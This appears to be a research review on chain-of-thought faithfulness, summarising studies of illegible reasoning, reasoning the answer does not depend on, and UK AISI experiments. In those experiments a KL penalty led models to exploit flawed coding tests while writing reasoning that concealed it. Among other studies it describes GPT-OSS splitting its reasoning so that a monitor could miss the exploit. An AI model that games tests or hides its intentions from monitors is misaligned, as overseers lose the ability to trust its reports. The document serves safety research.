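If mixing languages helps a model reason, forbidding it should lower accuracy. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that forcing Chinese-English models to use one language lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 5.6 percentage points. However, they imposed the restriction while the models were generating text, after training. A model that has learned to mix languages may do badly when it suddenly can't, even if training it in one language from the start would have lowered its accuracy very little.

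Mixing languages does not always help. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser language switching had no significant effect on accuracy. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) mentions an earlier study of logic problems in which unmixed responses were more accurate.

Garbled reasoning is harder to measure. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the phrase "Ear illusions" and seems meaningless. In 2025, Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models often wrote illegible passages. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the DeepSeek-R1 measurement with the same 100 science questions and grader, GPT-4o, but a different hosting company.

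| Host | Average illegibility | Responses scoring 7 or more | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% |
| Re-run | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% |

Much of the gibberish attributed to DeepSeek-R1's training probably appeared because the original host had set the model up badly. Jose found the re-run convincing and agreed that it undermined some of the paper's claims. These measurements also can't show whether a KL penalty reduces illegibility, because they don't compare models trained with and without one.

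### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Readable reasoning may have little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer depends on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. At each possible cut, they compared the probability of the model's original answer with its probability after the full reasoning, then averaged the differences. A score near zero means that the original answer was about as likely before the model wrote any reasoning as after it wrote all of it.

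They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 puzzle tasks, rewarding only the answer. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. A second measure, whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so the reasoning seems to have contributed little.

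Yu and colleagues then added both measures to the reward. The model's answers came to depend more on its reasoning, which also became easier to follow. Accuracy matched that of ordinary training, so scoring the reasoning doesn't always lower performance. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning beforehand also helped.

### The UK AISI experiments

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report in *Preliminary investigation* (2026) that a KL penalty can make reasoning less faithful. They first noticed this by accident while reading output from earlier training runs.

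Researchers gave models programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The tests that checked the code had flaws, and the prompt described these flaws and told the models not to exploit them. But a program that passed by exploiting a flaw received the same reward as a real solution. Because there were so few real solutions to reinforce, the models learned to exploit the tests. The researchers trained the models with β = 0 or β = 0.02 and used another language model to judge whether the models' reasoning matched their code.

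They ran each version three times with Olmo 32B, an open model, using different random seeds. Without the penalty, the reasoning generally acknowledged the exploit. With it, the model more often wrote reasoning that looked like an honest attempt to solve the problem, then produced code that exploited the tests. In a single comparison with Qwen-2.5-32B, the share of unfaithful reasoning was already about 70% without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had given it a strong tendency to write ordinary reasoning.

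### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

No scorer in these experiments assessed the reasoning, apart from a small reward for correct formatting, but the KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. In its standard form, the penalty subtracts from the reward, for each token, β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Suppose the policy always states the exploit in a sentence that the reference model would write once in 1,000 attempts. At β = 0.02, that sentence reduces the reward by 0.02 × log 1,000 = 0.14. The reward for passing the tests is 4, so if the exploit depends on the sentence, training will keep it. If the exploit works just as well without the sentence, dropping it raises the total reward by 0.14.

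UK AISI treats the KL penalty as an implicit reward on the chain of thought for staying close to the reference model. The reasoning was much closer to the reference model's in the unfaithful runs than in the faithful ones, which fits this explanation. The KL term made up only 2–3% of the training loss, so a weak penalty was enough to have this effect.

The researchers relate this to a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which splits the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict if the reasoning that earns a high score cannot describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output, and the framework predicts that the reasoning will then become obscure or unfaithful. UK AISI shows that the conflicting part can be a KL penalty that nobody intended as a reward for reasoning. A language-consistency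 reward seems much less likely to conflict, because a model can describe an exploit in English as easily as it can describe a real solution.

The optimum under a KL penalty complicates this explanation, because equally rewarded responses keep the same relative proportions as in the reference model. If 80% of the reference model's rare exploits come with an announcement, 80% will at the optimum too. An announcement is improbable, but it makes the exploit code that follows much more probable, and the KL for the whole response counts both effects. A penalty that treats each token separately in the loss, as GRPO's does, leaves out the second effect and so discourages announcements too strongly. UK AISI used a GRPO-style penalty, so some of the unfaithfulness may come from how the penalty is calculated. Repeating the experiment with the whole-response gradient would test this.

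The mechanism also requires an exploit that the model can carry out without writing about it. If the model needs written reasoning to find the exploit, UK AISI expects the task reward to outweigh the penalty and keep the reasoning faithful. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini to find known exploits in several existing test environments without reasoning first, and the models almost always succeeded.

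### Remedies and their side effects

Removing the penalty is the simplest remedy, but it may make the reasoning less readable. UK AISI also tried applying the penalty only to the code, which reduced the unfaithful share to about half. The penalty on the reasoning was therefore an important cause, but probably not the only one.

The other remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning then became almost completely faithful, but the model still exploited the tests, because an exploit earned a reward of 4 if the reasoning admitted it and 3.5 if it didn't.

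The researchers worry that a model could learn to score well with the judge without becoming more faithful. Their result can't rule this out, because the same judge both supplied the training signal and measured the outcome. Scores from a different judge, or a test of whether changing the reasoning changes the code, would be better evidence.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that limited pressure on the reasoning need not do obvious damage. OpenAI accidentally gave some of its graders access to the chain of thought during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning supports monitoring stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. Redwood still warns that such training could teach a model to leave signs of misalignment out of its reasoning.

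UK AISI also evaluated the trained models for other kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models that exploited the tests openly had a misalignment rate about three times as high as those that did so without saying so. This held both for models trained without a penalty and for models trained with a penalty plus the faithfulness reward. A model that repeatedly writes out a decision to break the rules may learn a more general willingness to break them, while the others learn only a narrow habit. If so, the KL penalty made the exploitation harder to see but also limited how far it spread. Fixing the tests would still be better, because it removes the reason to exploit them.

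### Concealed or idle?

The model may not need written reasoning to exploit the tests, which would explain these results without it having learned to hide its intentions. A commenter on the team's earlier post took one of the released models, removed its reasoning completely and let it write the code. All 20 samples still exploited the tests. The model failed badly at the actual programming problem but carried out the exploit correctly.

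On this account, the exploit had become a habit that needed no planning, and the reasoning was left over from solving problems honestly. This is compatible with UK AISI's explanation. If the exploit doesn't depend on the reasoning, the task reward no longer affects the content of the reasoning, and even a weak penalty can pull it back towards the reference model's usual text. UK AISI also considered whether the models had memorised the exploits, but doubts that this alone explains the unfaithfulness, because without the penalty Olmo could learn the same exploits and still describe them.

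The experiments made memorisation easy because there were only three exploits, they all worked on every problem, and the prompt described them. More varied flaws might force a model to reason about each one, which should keep the reasoning closer to the code. The main comparison also covers only two models and one non-zero value of β, with a single pair of runs for Qwen.

Exploits are also hard to detect reliably in written reasoning. The team's earlier work searched for words connected with exploits, which can wrongly count a model as exploiting when it mentions an exploit only to reject it. The later experiments used a language-model judge, which can also make mistakes. When the researchers read the output of another model, GPT-OSS, they found that it had learned to write two separate pieces of reasoning and describe the exploit in only one, so a monitor that read only the other would have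 missed it.

A reader gets no warning of the exploit whether the reasoning is concealed or idle, but the difference matters when choosing a test. Yu and colleagues' method of cutting the reasoning short can identify idle reasoning without a judge interpreting the text. It would not catch a model that uses its reasoning to plan one thing while describing another.
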